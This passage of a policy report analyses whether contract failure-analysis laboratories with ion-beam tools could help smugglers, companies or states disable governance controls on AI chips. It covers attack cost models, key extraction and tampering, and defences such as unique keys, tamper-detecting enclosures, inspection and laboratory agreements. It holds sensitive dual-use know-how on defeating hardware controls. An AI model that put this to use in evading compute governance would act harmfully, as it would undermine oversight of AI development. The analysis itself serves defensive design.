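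One seller, OnePCBA, describes its business in unusual detail on its page *IC Unlock Service*, which is in rough English and has figures up to September 2011. It charges "a few hundred yuan", or less than about $150 at the time, to unlock a chip that it says might earn the customer millions. The customer pays half in advance, receives one or two copies to test, and pays the rest if they work. On the page, OnePCBA asks for the exact model of the chip but does not ask who owns the program.

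OnePCBA's claim that it can unlock every chip model on the market is not believable. Its list of failures gives a better idea of what it accepts: mostly simple microcontrollers, such as Microchip's PIC16F716 and Atmel's ATmega48, along with some small programmable logic chips. It reports a failure rate of about 1% and more than 200 failed chips since 2004, which implies roughly 20,000 jobs in seven years. The numbers are the seller's own, but the work appears to be routine for the company.

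The company uses software for some chips. For others, it opens the package and edits the circuit with a focused ion beam to switch off the chip's protection, after which an ordinary programming device can read the memory. An attacker would want to switch off the protection on many governed chips in the same way, but these microcontrollers are far simpler than an AI processor and have much larger wires.

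OnePCBA also gives the best evidence that this trade uses other people's instruments. It says it requires the deposit partly because it has to use "the equipment of other organizations (such as FIB machine)". It complains that the ion-beam machines in Shanghai are mostly cast-offs from Taiwan or the United States and often break down. It doesn't say who owns the machines, which could belong to contract laboratories, universities or other decryption firms.

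An owner might see only an ordinary circuit-edit job, but an operator who made the same cut for the same customer every week would probably work out what it was for.

The price limits how much ion-beam time each job can include. Even at Anderson's $100 an hour, the whole fee would buy less than an hour and a half. Either the edits are very quick, the machines are very cheap to hire, or the quoted price applies mainly to chips that OnePCBA can unlock with software. One company's marketing isn't enough evidence to determine which explanation is right, or how many of its competitors work the same way.

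### Lawful work that looks much the same

Many people have legitimate reasons to pay for information from inside a chip. A company that suspects a competitor of infringing its patents may need photographs of the competitor's circuits. Makers of replacement printer cartridges reverse-engineer the chips that printers use to reject other brands, and Anderson writes that doing this for compatibility is lawful. Manufacturers have also given his research group samples of their competitors' products to break.

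Other customers want to recover code they have lost, such as a factory that depends on a discontinued controller and can't find its original code. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis* advertises code recovery for such cases and lists ion-beam work as one of the methods. A competitor could use the same service to copy a program.

A request to extract a cryptographic key from a security chip can be honest, since owners of cryptocurrency may ask for help reading a key from their own device. In January 2022 the American hardware specialist Joe Grand described recovering about $2 million in cryptocurrency for a man who had forgotten the PIN to his hardware wallet. Grand disrupted the chip electrically, but a wallet with better protection might require an ion beam.

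General catalogues also include this kind of work. ACS Material lists "probe station signal extraction" alongside circuit edit, as a service for engineers debugging their own products.

These explanations are more convincing for some jobs on an AI processor than for others. Patent analysis could account for delayering and photographing the whole chip, but it would be a strange reason to read the fuses that hold a private key. Recovering lost data would be an even stranger reason, because the buyer of an H100 never had that key. An engineer who knew what the fuses were for would have good reason to question a request to read them.

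### Why contract laboratories are hard to find in the record

The table puts the cases closest to a contract failure-analysis laboratory first.

| Case | Who did the work | Contract laboratory's role | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-television pirates, late 1990s | Commercial reverse-engineering laboratories | Closely related firms took part; names and knowledge unclear | Expert's textbook | Anderson |
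| Chip decryption | OnePCBA, partly on other organisations' ion beams | Possible, perhaps unknowingly | Seller's own page | OnePCBA |
| Infineon chip, 2010 | Tarnovsky, probably on rented equipment | Possible; owner unnamed | His slides and press reports | Tarnovsky, Wilson |
| Kwak's attempt on Dish Network's card | Unnamed third party | Probably none | Guilty pleas | U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California |
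| Canadian pirate dealers | Hired programmers | None reported | Press interviews | Wired |
| NDS and NagraStar's card | NDS's own engineers | None reported | Court testimony, reported in the press | Next TV |

No laboratory has been named, but this is only weak evidence that none has taken part. Most jobs are confidential, and a customer who had paid for an illegal one would have no reason to disclose it. A laboratory that had been deceived might never learn that it had helped with an attack. Even Tarnovsky, who presented his attack at a public conference, did not name the owner of the ion beam in his slides.

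Pay-television piracy was also unusually visible because pirates had to sell their cards to make money, so broadcasters could buy the cards, study them and sue. Somebody who disabled the controls on AI processors in their own data centre would have nothing to sell. The first sign might be a chip that stopped reporting or gave a false location, and that wouldn't lead investigators to a laboratory.

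Another, more innocent reason is that most of these attackers could manage without a well-equipped laboratory, because their targets were old or simple. *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* describes how Gerlinsky studied a 1990s pay-television chip with his own microscopes, one of them part of a set-up worth about $10,000. Nobody could work on the transistors of a 5 nm processor with such equipment. Attackers of such a chip who lacked access to a state or chipmaker's laboratory would have much more reason to hire a contract laboratory than the pirates did, so past cases may understate how often they would try.

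The court files from lawsuits against the reverse-engineering laboratories are the most promising source of better evidence. They might show what the pirates asked for, what they paid and what the laboratories knew about them.

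## Cost models and arguments about hiring a laboratory against governed chips

A contract laboratory would be most useful to an attacker who wants to read a shared secret, or who needs help studying a governed chip before attacking it another way. It would be less useful for modifying thousands of AI processors, which would probably keep more than a dozen instruments busy for a year. A customer who could afford that much work could also afford to buy the instruments. These conclusions rest on a simple cost model, and nobody has published good figures for two of its inputs, the success rate and the cost of understanding the chip.

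### The cost model

An attacker first has to find the control, work out how it operates and practise on spare chips, at a one-time cost F. The attacker wants N working chips without the control. Each attempt takes h hours on an instrument that costs r per hour, and a share s of the attempts succeed. A failed attempt ruins a chip worth V.

On average the attacker needs 1/s attempts for each working chip, so machine time costs hr/s. All but one of those attempts ruin a chip, which adds V(1 − s)/s. A per-chip attack therefore costs:

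F + N × (hr/s + V(1 − s)/s)

An attack on a shared secret costs about F, however many chips it unlocks.

Suppose that each attempt takes ten hours at $500 an hour, that 80% of attempts succeed, and that a chip is worth $30,000. Each working chip then costs $6,250 in machine time and $7,500 in ruined chips, or $13,750 in total. To get 10,000 working chips, the attacker would spend $137.5 million in addition to F, use 125,000 tool hours and ruin 2,500 chips.

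F is harder to illustrate. A guess is $10 million, which would cover twenty specialists for a year at $200,000 each, 100 sacrificed chips and 6,000 hours of instrument time. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Tarnovsky's work on a far simpler security chip would have cost about $200,000 commercially.

If the research cost F is $10 million, it adds $1,000 per chip for a buyer who wants 10,000 chips and $100,000 per chip for one who wants 100. Small buyers therefore need cheap research, while large buyers need each edit to be cheap and reliable. Reading a shared secret would cost about $10 million in total, compared with $147.5 million for modifying 10,000 chips.

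### What the work costs

American universities publish the hourly rates they charge companies to use a focused ion beam. Clemson's *Billing Rates* lists $175 for 2026–27, and NC State (2026) charges $263. The *Corporate Fee Schedule 2025-2026* (2026) of the University of Central Florida's Materials Characterization Facility lists one machine at $250 and another at $350. With an operator, the rate is $194 in Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025) and $280 in the University of New Mexico's *Laboratory Rates*. The *Fiscal Year 2027 (July '26–June '27) Rates* of CAMCOR, at the University of Oregon, lists electron-microscopy services with a technician at up to $702, though that price may not be for ion-beam work.

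Researchers mostly use such machines to cut and photograph samples. An instrument that can edit a 5 nm chip is more specialised, and a commercial laboratory has to make a profit, so $500 an hour is a plausible guess at the price of the work an attacker would need.

EAG Laboratories says a circuit edit costs "hundreds or thousands of dollars" and takes a matter of hours. The example's $5,000 per attempt fits that range. But these are 2020 figures for customers who could supply the layout.

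*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses $30,000 as the value of an H100 chip, based on a 2023 report. Newer processors cost more, and a buyer who cannot legally import them may have to pay a large premium.

There is no comparable source for the success rate, so the table below shows how the cost changes with different assumptions. It values a chip at $30,000 and leaves out F. An instrument running 80% of the time would provide about 7,000 hours a year.

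| Scenario | Hours per attempt | Hourly rate | Success rate | Cost per working chip | Cost of 10,000 chips | Tool hours for 10,000 chips | Instruments needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | $200 | 95% | $2,200 | $22 million | 32,000 | 5 |
| Example above | 10 | $500 | 80% | $13,750 | $137.5 million | 125,000 | 18 |
| Hard | 20 | $700 | 40% | $80,000 | $800 million | 500,000 | 71 |
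| Very hard | 40 | $700 | 10% | $550,000 | $5.5 billion | 4 million | 571 |

The success rate affects the cost of each working chip much more than the hourly rate does. In the example, doubling the hourly rate to $1,000 would raise that cost by 45%, to $20,000, while halving the success rate to 40% would more than quadruple it, to $57,500. Once the success rate falls below about 58%, unlocking a chip costs more than buying another H100.

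The tool hours are also a serious obstacle. In the example, machine time for 10,000 chips would cost $62.5 million, which is not far below WinTech Nano's 2025 revenue of about $74 million and about ten times what MSSCORPS would earn in a year from failure analysis at its late-2025 rate. A laboratory could not fit such a job in between its other work, and most of its staff would notice it.

### What the model leaves out

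The attacker also has to prepare each chip, restore its cooling afterwards and test it. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, charges up to HK$920 (about US$118) to open a device by hand, according to its *Equipment List* (2024). An AI processor would probably cost far more to open because its package is large and bends easily. If the extra work took a technician 24 hours per chip at Virginia Tech's hourly staff rate of $92, it would add about $2,800 for each working chip in the example.

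Reliability could matter even more. A designer testing a correction needs a few chips to work for a few weeks, but a data centre needs thousands to run hot for years. If a quarter of the edited chips passed their first test and then failed early, the effective success rate would fall from 80% to 60%, and the cost of each lasting chip would double to about $28,000.

The model uses the same time and risk of failure for every edit, but an operator who repeats one edit should get faster and ruin fewer chips, which would lower the cost. EAG Laboratories already offers to copy a proven edit onto hundreds of devices, so the example may overstate the cost of a large batch.

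### Could anyone with enough money do it?

Rambus, an American company that designs security circuits, warns chip designers that the most sophisticated attackers will have leading-edge failure-analysis equipment. It argues that nobody can bring a chip with 10 billion transistors to market without such equipment, so suitable instruments must exist for each new generation. Rambus also considers it almost impossible to stop someone from using an ion beam on a chip, because the beam is just another processing step after manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues add that focused ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper.

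The model supports this view on price. Even a 20-hour attempt at $700 an hour costs $14,000, less than half the price of an H100, so the cost of machine time would rarely stop a serious attacker. But the existence of the instruments is little evidence of how often an edit would succeed without the designer's layout, or how long the chip would last afterward. Rambus, which also sells protection against these attacks, writes that they typically originate from national laboratories and other state-funded groups, not from ordinary buyers.

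*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly exploit weak firmware and faulty licence checks. Well-funded private groups in permissive countries can also measure a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. Only states, which have specialised failure-analysis laboratories, can realistically edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip.

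Contract laboratories make the last two tiers less distinct, because a private group can hire skills that Ansari attributes only to states. How far the group could get depends on whether a laboratory would take the job, and the group would also need its own security experts to tell the laboratory what to look for.

### Do advanced nodes and large numbers defeat the attack?

Petrie argues that the features on chips below 7 nm are too small for the most common ion-beam editing tools, which use gallium. This would lower the success rate in the model, perhaps to almost zero. However, EAG Laboratories has edited 7 nm chips, and MSSCORPS advertises edits from the back of 5 nm chips, so some laboratories can work around small features in favourable places on the chip.

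Ansari argues more broadly that editing or probing thousands of individual chips is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". He gives no calculation, and the example does not support his claim. Petrie's main adversary is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The attack would cost $147.5 million including F, about 15% of that budget, and the chips would cost twice as much as the attack. In the hard scenario, the attack would use most of the budget and the rest would not cover the chips, so Ansari would be right.

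The plausibility of the attack therefore depends on how many edits it takes to disable the control. If the control sits in one place and the attacker needs three edits, each with a 95% chance of success, about 86% of the chips survive. Petrie's off-switch would require far more edits, because an attacker has to disable most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If that took 5,000 edits, each with a 99.9% chance of success, only 0.7% of the chips would survive (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and the attacker would ruin about 150 chips, worth $4.4 million, for each one that worked.

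Petrie would make each edit riskier by placing the security transistors right next to the ones that do essential work. He also suggests putting some blocks in the logic layers of the memory stacks, where they are hard to reach.

Scattering the blocks does not protect against a flaw in their design. If all 10,000 are copies, they share any flaw, and an attacker who found it might not need to edit anything. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block once designers add protection against power measurements and voltage glitches. Petrie recommends using several independently designed types of block, so that an attacker would have to find a separate flaw in each.

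### Would an attacker need to hire a laboratory?

A state that already has suitable laboratories would have little reason to hire one for a large job. MA-tek paid $5 million for its most advanced electron microscope. If a suitable ion-beam instrument cost the same, 18 of them would cost $90 million, while renting the machine time in the example would cost $62.5 million. The state would also have to pay operators, but it would keep the instruments and would not have to reveal the work to an outside laboratory. Hiring makes more sense for research, because 6,000 hours of instrument time is less than one machine provides in a year, and the attacker may need several different machines for only a few weeks each.

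Other attackers may not need to open the chip. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap, simple attack that defeated the latest confidential computing protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. It uses a small piece of hardware on the motherboard and requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a governed chip would have. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* reports that some attacks that once required equipment beside the chip are now possible through the sensors inside it.

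Controls that rely on existing chips look especially vulnerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it possible to add operating licences to current AI chips through firmware, but very unlikely that the licences would withstand an attack by a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects mechanisms inside AI chips to have design flaws that cannot be fixed, unless governments and companies make a major effort to prevent them. It mentions a graduate student who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high security certification.

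This kind of attack takes almost no time per chip and rarely ruins one, so its cost is close to F, as with a shared secret. Attackers would presumably look for such a flaw first. Hiring a laboratory becomes more attractive only once designers have fixed the weaknesses that are cheaper to exploit. Since current controls have hardly any protection against the chips' owners, the threat from contract laboratories is probably greater for future governed chips than for the first ones.

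A hired laboratory could still help find a cheap attack. Working on only a few samples, its engineers might photograph part of a chip or recover hidden firmware, and the customer could use what they learned to find a flaw shared by every copy.

### A smuggler

A smuggler would have little reason to attack a chip that only reports its location. The report may expose the diversion, but usually after the smuggler has sold the chip and moved on. The smuggler would have more reason to attack a control that stops the chip from working, because it makes the chip worthless.

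Even then, only a large operation could pay for the research. With the example's figures and an F of $10 million, modifying a chip costs less than its $30,000 value only if the smuggler sells more than about 600 chips. The Texas scheme uncovered by American prosecutors involved at least $160 million worth of processors, or roughly 5,300 at $30,000 each. Unlocking that many would cost about $15,600 per chip, so the smuggler would have to charge customers about 50% more.

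The larger laboratories would probably refuse such a job, and there is no evidence that the firms in the chip-decryption trade can edit a 5 nm processor. Any firm that received thousands of identical AI processors would almost certainly realise that something was wrong. Editing 5,300 chips would occupy nine or ten instruments for a year, so the shortage of machine time would probably stop this buyer before any check on customers did.

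A shared secret would remove that obstacle. The smuggler could send a laboratory a few chips, or buy the secret from someone who had already extracted it, and the laboratory might never learn that its customer was a smuggler.

### A Chinese AI company

A Chinese AI company might want tens of thousands of chips, so it could spread F across them and would care mainly about reliability. It could also rent computing power abroad, buy Chinese processors or look for older chips without controls, and it would compare the cost of the attack with the cheapest of these alternatives rather than with the price of an H100.

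The laboratories most likely to be hired to attack governed chips are WinTech Nano, MA-tek's mainland branches and Sushi iST. WinTech Nano and MA-tek would risk their foreign business by knowingly taking a large job of this kind, but they might well accept a modest one that looked like security testing.

The laboratory may not learn much from an order about the purpose of the work. IHEP's instructions for adding contact pads, for example, give the locations of the pads but not what they are for. An engineer who received similar instructions for an AI processor might recognise the chip but not the circuit. During research, a laboratory could therefore help an AI company attack a governed chip without knowing it.

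The company's own interests might restrain it more than the laboratory's suspicions would. If Nvidia or the American government found out, the company could lose access to licensed chips. It would also have to fill a data centre with modified processors that the manufacturer wouldn't repair. The company would much prefer a secret it could use without physically altering the chips.

### A state

A state with its own advanced laboratories would hire a contract laboratory mainly when it needed extra capacity or an unusual skill. A contract laboratory in China might never know who its customer was, and neither a questionnaire nor American law would be likely to stop the work.

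States without such laboratories have more reason to hire one abroad. They could pay for F but might find it hard to buy the instruments and recruit experienced operators. A foreign laboratory would be the quickest way to get both, but it would be more likely than a domestic one to question the buyer, particularly if the buyer was from a sanctioned country. Screening could therefore at least delay such a state.

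The design of the chip matters much more against a state with its own laboratories. A state could pay for the example's attack on 10,000 chips out of a modest defence budget, but scattered controls might still make the attack fail. Ansari thinks such a state is a greater threat to the supply chain, where it could plant a weakness that spreads through a whole production run during design, manufacture or packaging.

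### Giving each chip its own key

If each chip has a unique key, an attacker must extract a key from every chip instead of extracting one shared secret. If reading the key destroys the chip, the attacker also loses the chip's value, V, each time, and the total cost is at least F + N(hr + V). With the example's figures, each stolen key would cost $35,000 even if every attempt succeeded.

The stolen key may be of little use if extracting it destroys the chip. To defeat a location check, the attacker needs a chip to compute in one country while another device answers for it in a different one. A destroyed chip can't compute, so its identity would help only if another chip could take it over. The attacker would then lose one processor to disguise another, and the verifier could cancel the identity of any chip it knew had been destroyed.

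Unique keys give much less protection if an attacker can read them without damaging the chip, as the Berlin group did with older programmable chips. For designers of governed chips, whether a chip still works after an expert reads its key may therefore matter more than whether the expert can read the key at all.

Another approach identifies a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the small differences in delay between parts of a processor as a fingerprint. Another machine did not reproduce the enrolled chip's pattern of delays. The paper combines this fingerprint with a location check based on how long the chip takes to reply. If signals travel through the cables at two-thirds the speed of light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

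This leaves no key to read, but the method is meant for owners who cooperate. Someone with physical control can refuse to run the test, and a slow reply does not prove the chip is far away, because the owner can add delay. An owner who has measured the fingerprint might also try to imitate it in software.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

An enclosure can make opening a chip riskier. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish enclosures that leave visible evidence of tampering from those that respond to it, for example by deleting the key that the processor needs to start. One design surrounds the chip with a mesh of fine wires. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect.

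In the model, an enclosure that responds to tampering lowers the attacker's success rate. If it disabled half the chips before the attacker could begin editing, the attacker would ruin 1.5 chips for each working one, and the cost per working chip would rise from $13,750 to about $51,000. An enclosure that deleted a chip's key before an attacker could read it would be even more effective against key extraction.

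Many sensors need power, so an attacker might open the enclosure while the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding batteries, or using an enclosure whose manufacturing variations are measured to generate the key. Damaging such an enclosure changes the measurements and destroys the key, even if the power is off. Rambus was researching a similar idea for the metal wiring of the chip itself, so that cutting a wire with an ion beam would corrupt the key.

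Most existing enclosures protect small, cool devices such as payment hardware. An AI processor draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let the heat out without giving attackers a way in. Enclosures would also make repairs harder.

False alarms are another problem. If one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about two a week. If each one permanently disabled a $30,000 processor, the owner would lose about $3 million a year. That is only 0.1% of the chips' $3 billion value, but interruptions to long computations could cost more.

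### Inspection

Inspection makes it possible to punish an attack, rather than preventing it. Ansari compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material, which aim to make cheating leave evidence. Skorobogatov noted in 2011 that invasive attacks either leave evidence or destroy the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests supplementing weak firmware licences with security cameras, so that nobody can work on the chips unobserved.

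Inspectors could examine a random sample of processors instead of every one. If 1% of the processors in a data centre had been opened, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If 10% had been opened, a sample of 29 would be enough. An inspector would still have to recognise a carefully resealed processor, which is one reason to put processors in enclosures that are hard to copy.

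This favours inspection over stronger locks where inspectors have access and can tolerate some delay. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends considering enclosures that merely show tampering in the same circumstances. Neither inspection nor such an enclosure helps with smuggled chips in an unknown building, or with a government that doesn't mind being caught. A Chinese AI company that runs licensed chips under an inspection agreement would have much more to lose from being caught.

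### Agreements between laboratories

Laboratories could agree to ask for the designer's permission before editing a current AI processor or reading its key storage. They could exempt ordinary imaging and most other chips, so few honest customers would notice. Designers would have to answer quickly, since customers often want results within days.

The agreement would work best for circuit edit on advanced chips, because few firms have the necessary skill. An attacker who only wanted imaging could go to another laboratory.

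Subcontractors would have to join too. Eurofins FQL does its circuit edits at a partner's facility, so a promise from Eurofins FQL alone might not bind the people who operate the ion beam. University laboratories and owners of second-hand instruments would also be easy to miss.

Laboratories in mainland China might refuse to join an agreement that looked like enforcement of American export controls, and Chinese law could punish them for joining. A rule requiring the designer's consent, applied equally to Chinese and foreign chips, would be easier to defend, since Huawei presumably doesn't want outsiders rewiring its processors either. Lawyers would also have to check whether competing laboratories may agree to turn away the same customers.

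In the model, an agreement would raise F by forcing the buyer to deceive a laboratory, find one outside the agreement, or buy instruments and train operators. It wouldn't change the machine hours or the success rate. For a state with its own laboratories, the increase would be close to zero. For a smuggler or a private group, it could be millions of dollars and a year or more of delay, which would be well worth the effort of a short form and a phone call to the designer.

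### Is AI making the research cheaper?

AI could lower F by turning photographs of a chip into circuit diagrams, identifying what each circuit does and interpreting noisy measurements. The evidence that it has already done so for advanced chips is indirect. O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that machine-learning methods were defeating established defences against attacks that measure power use and other signals. In 2026, a review by Karadağ and colleagues found that research on reconstructing circuits still dealt mostly with older chips.

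WinTech Nano told investors in April 2026 that failure analysis depends too heavily on experts' experience, and that people still identify defects and write repetitive reports by hand. It plans to spend three years building AI models and agents to help with every stage, from receiving a customer's request to designing the tests and writing the report. It also wants to collect past cases from different process nodes in one database.

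The plan is for ordinary failure analysis, and the company has not yet shown that it works. If it succeeds, the same tools could help an engineer find an unfamiliar circuit faster. The database could also record how to open and measure a particular chip, so each new job on that chip would need less research.

Specialists' labour accounts for $4 million of the guessed $10 million for F, and the rest pays for chips and machine time. If AI did three-quarters of the specialists' work for almost nothing, F would fall by 30%, to $7 million. A buyer of 10,000 modified chips would save only $300 per chip, but an attacker trying to extract a shared secret would save 30% of the whole cost and might finish months earlier.

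AI could reduce F further if it helped attackers choose better experiments and ruin fewer chips. It could also make the laboratory unnecessary by finding a flaw in firmware or in a published design. AI models have improved quickly at other technical work, so designers of governed chips should probably assume that understanding a chip will become much cheaper during the years it takes to bring one to market. The cost of cutting a wire without ruining the processor may fall much more slowly.

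Automation would also change how laboratories screen customers. If software receives the order and designs the tests, fewer engineers will ask why someone wants a particular circuit exposed. The same software could check each order against a list of protected processors and send suspicious requests to a person, but WinTech Nano doesn't mention such a check in its plan.
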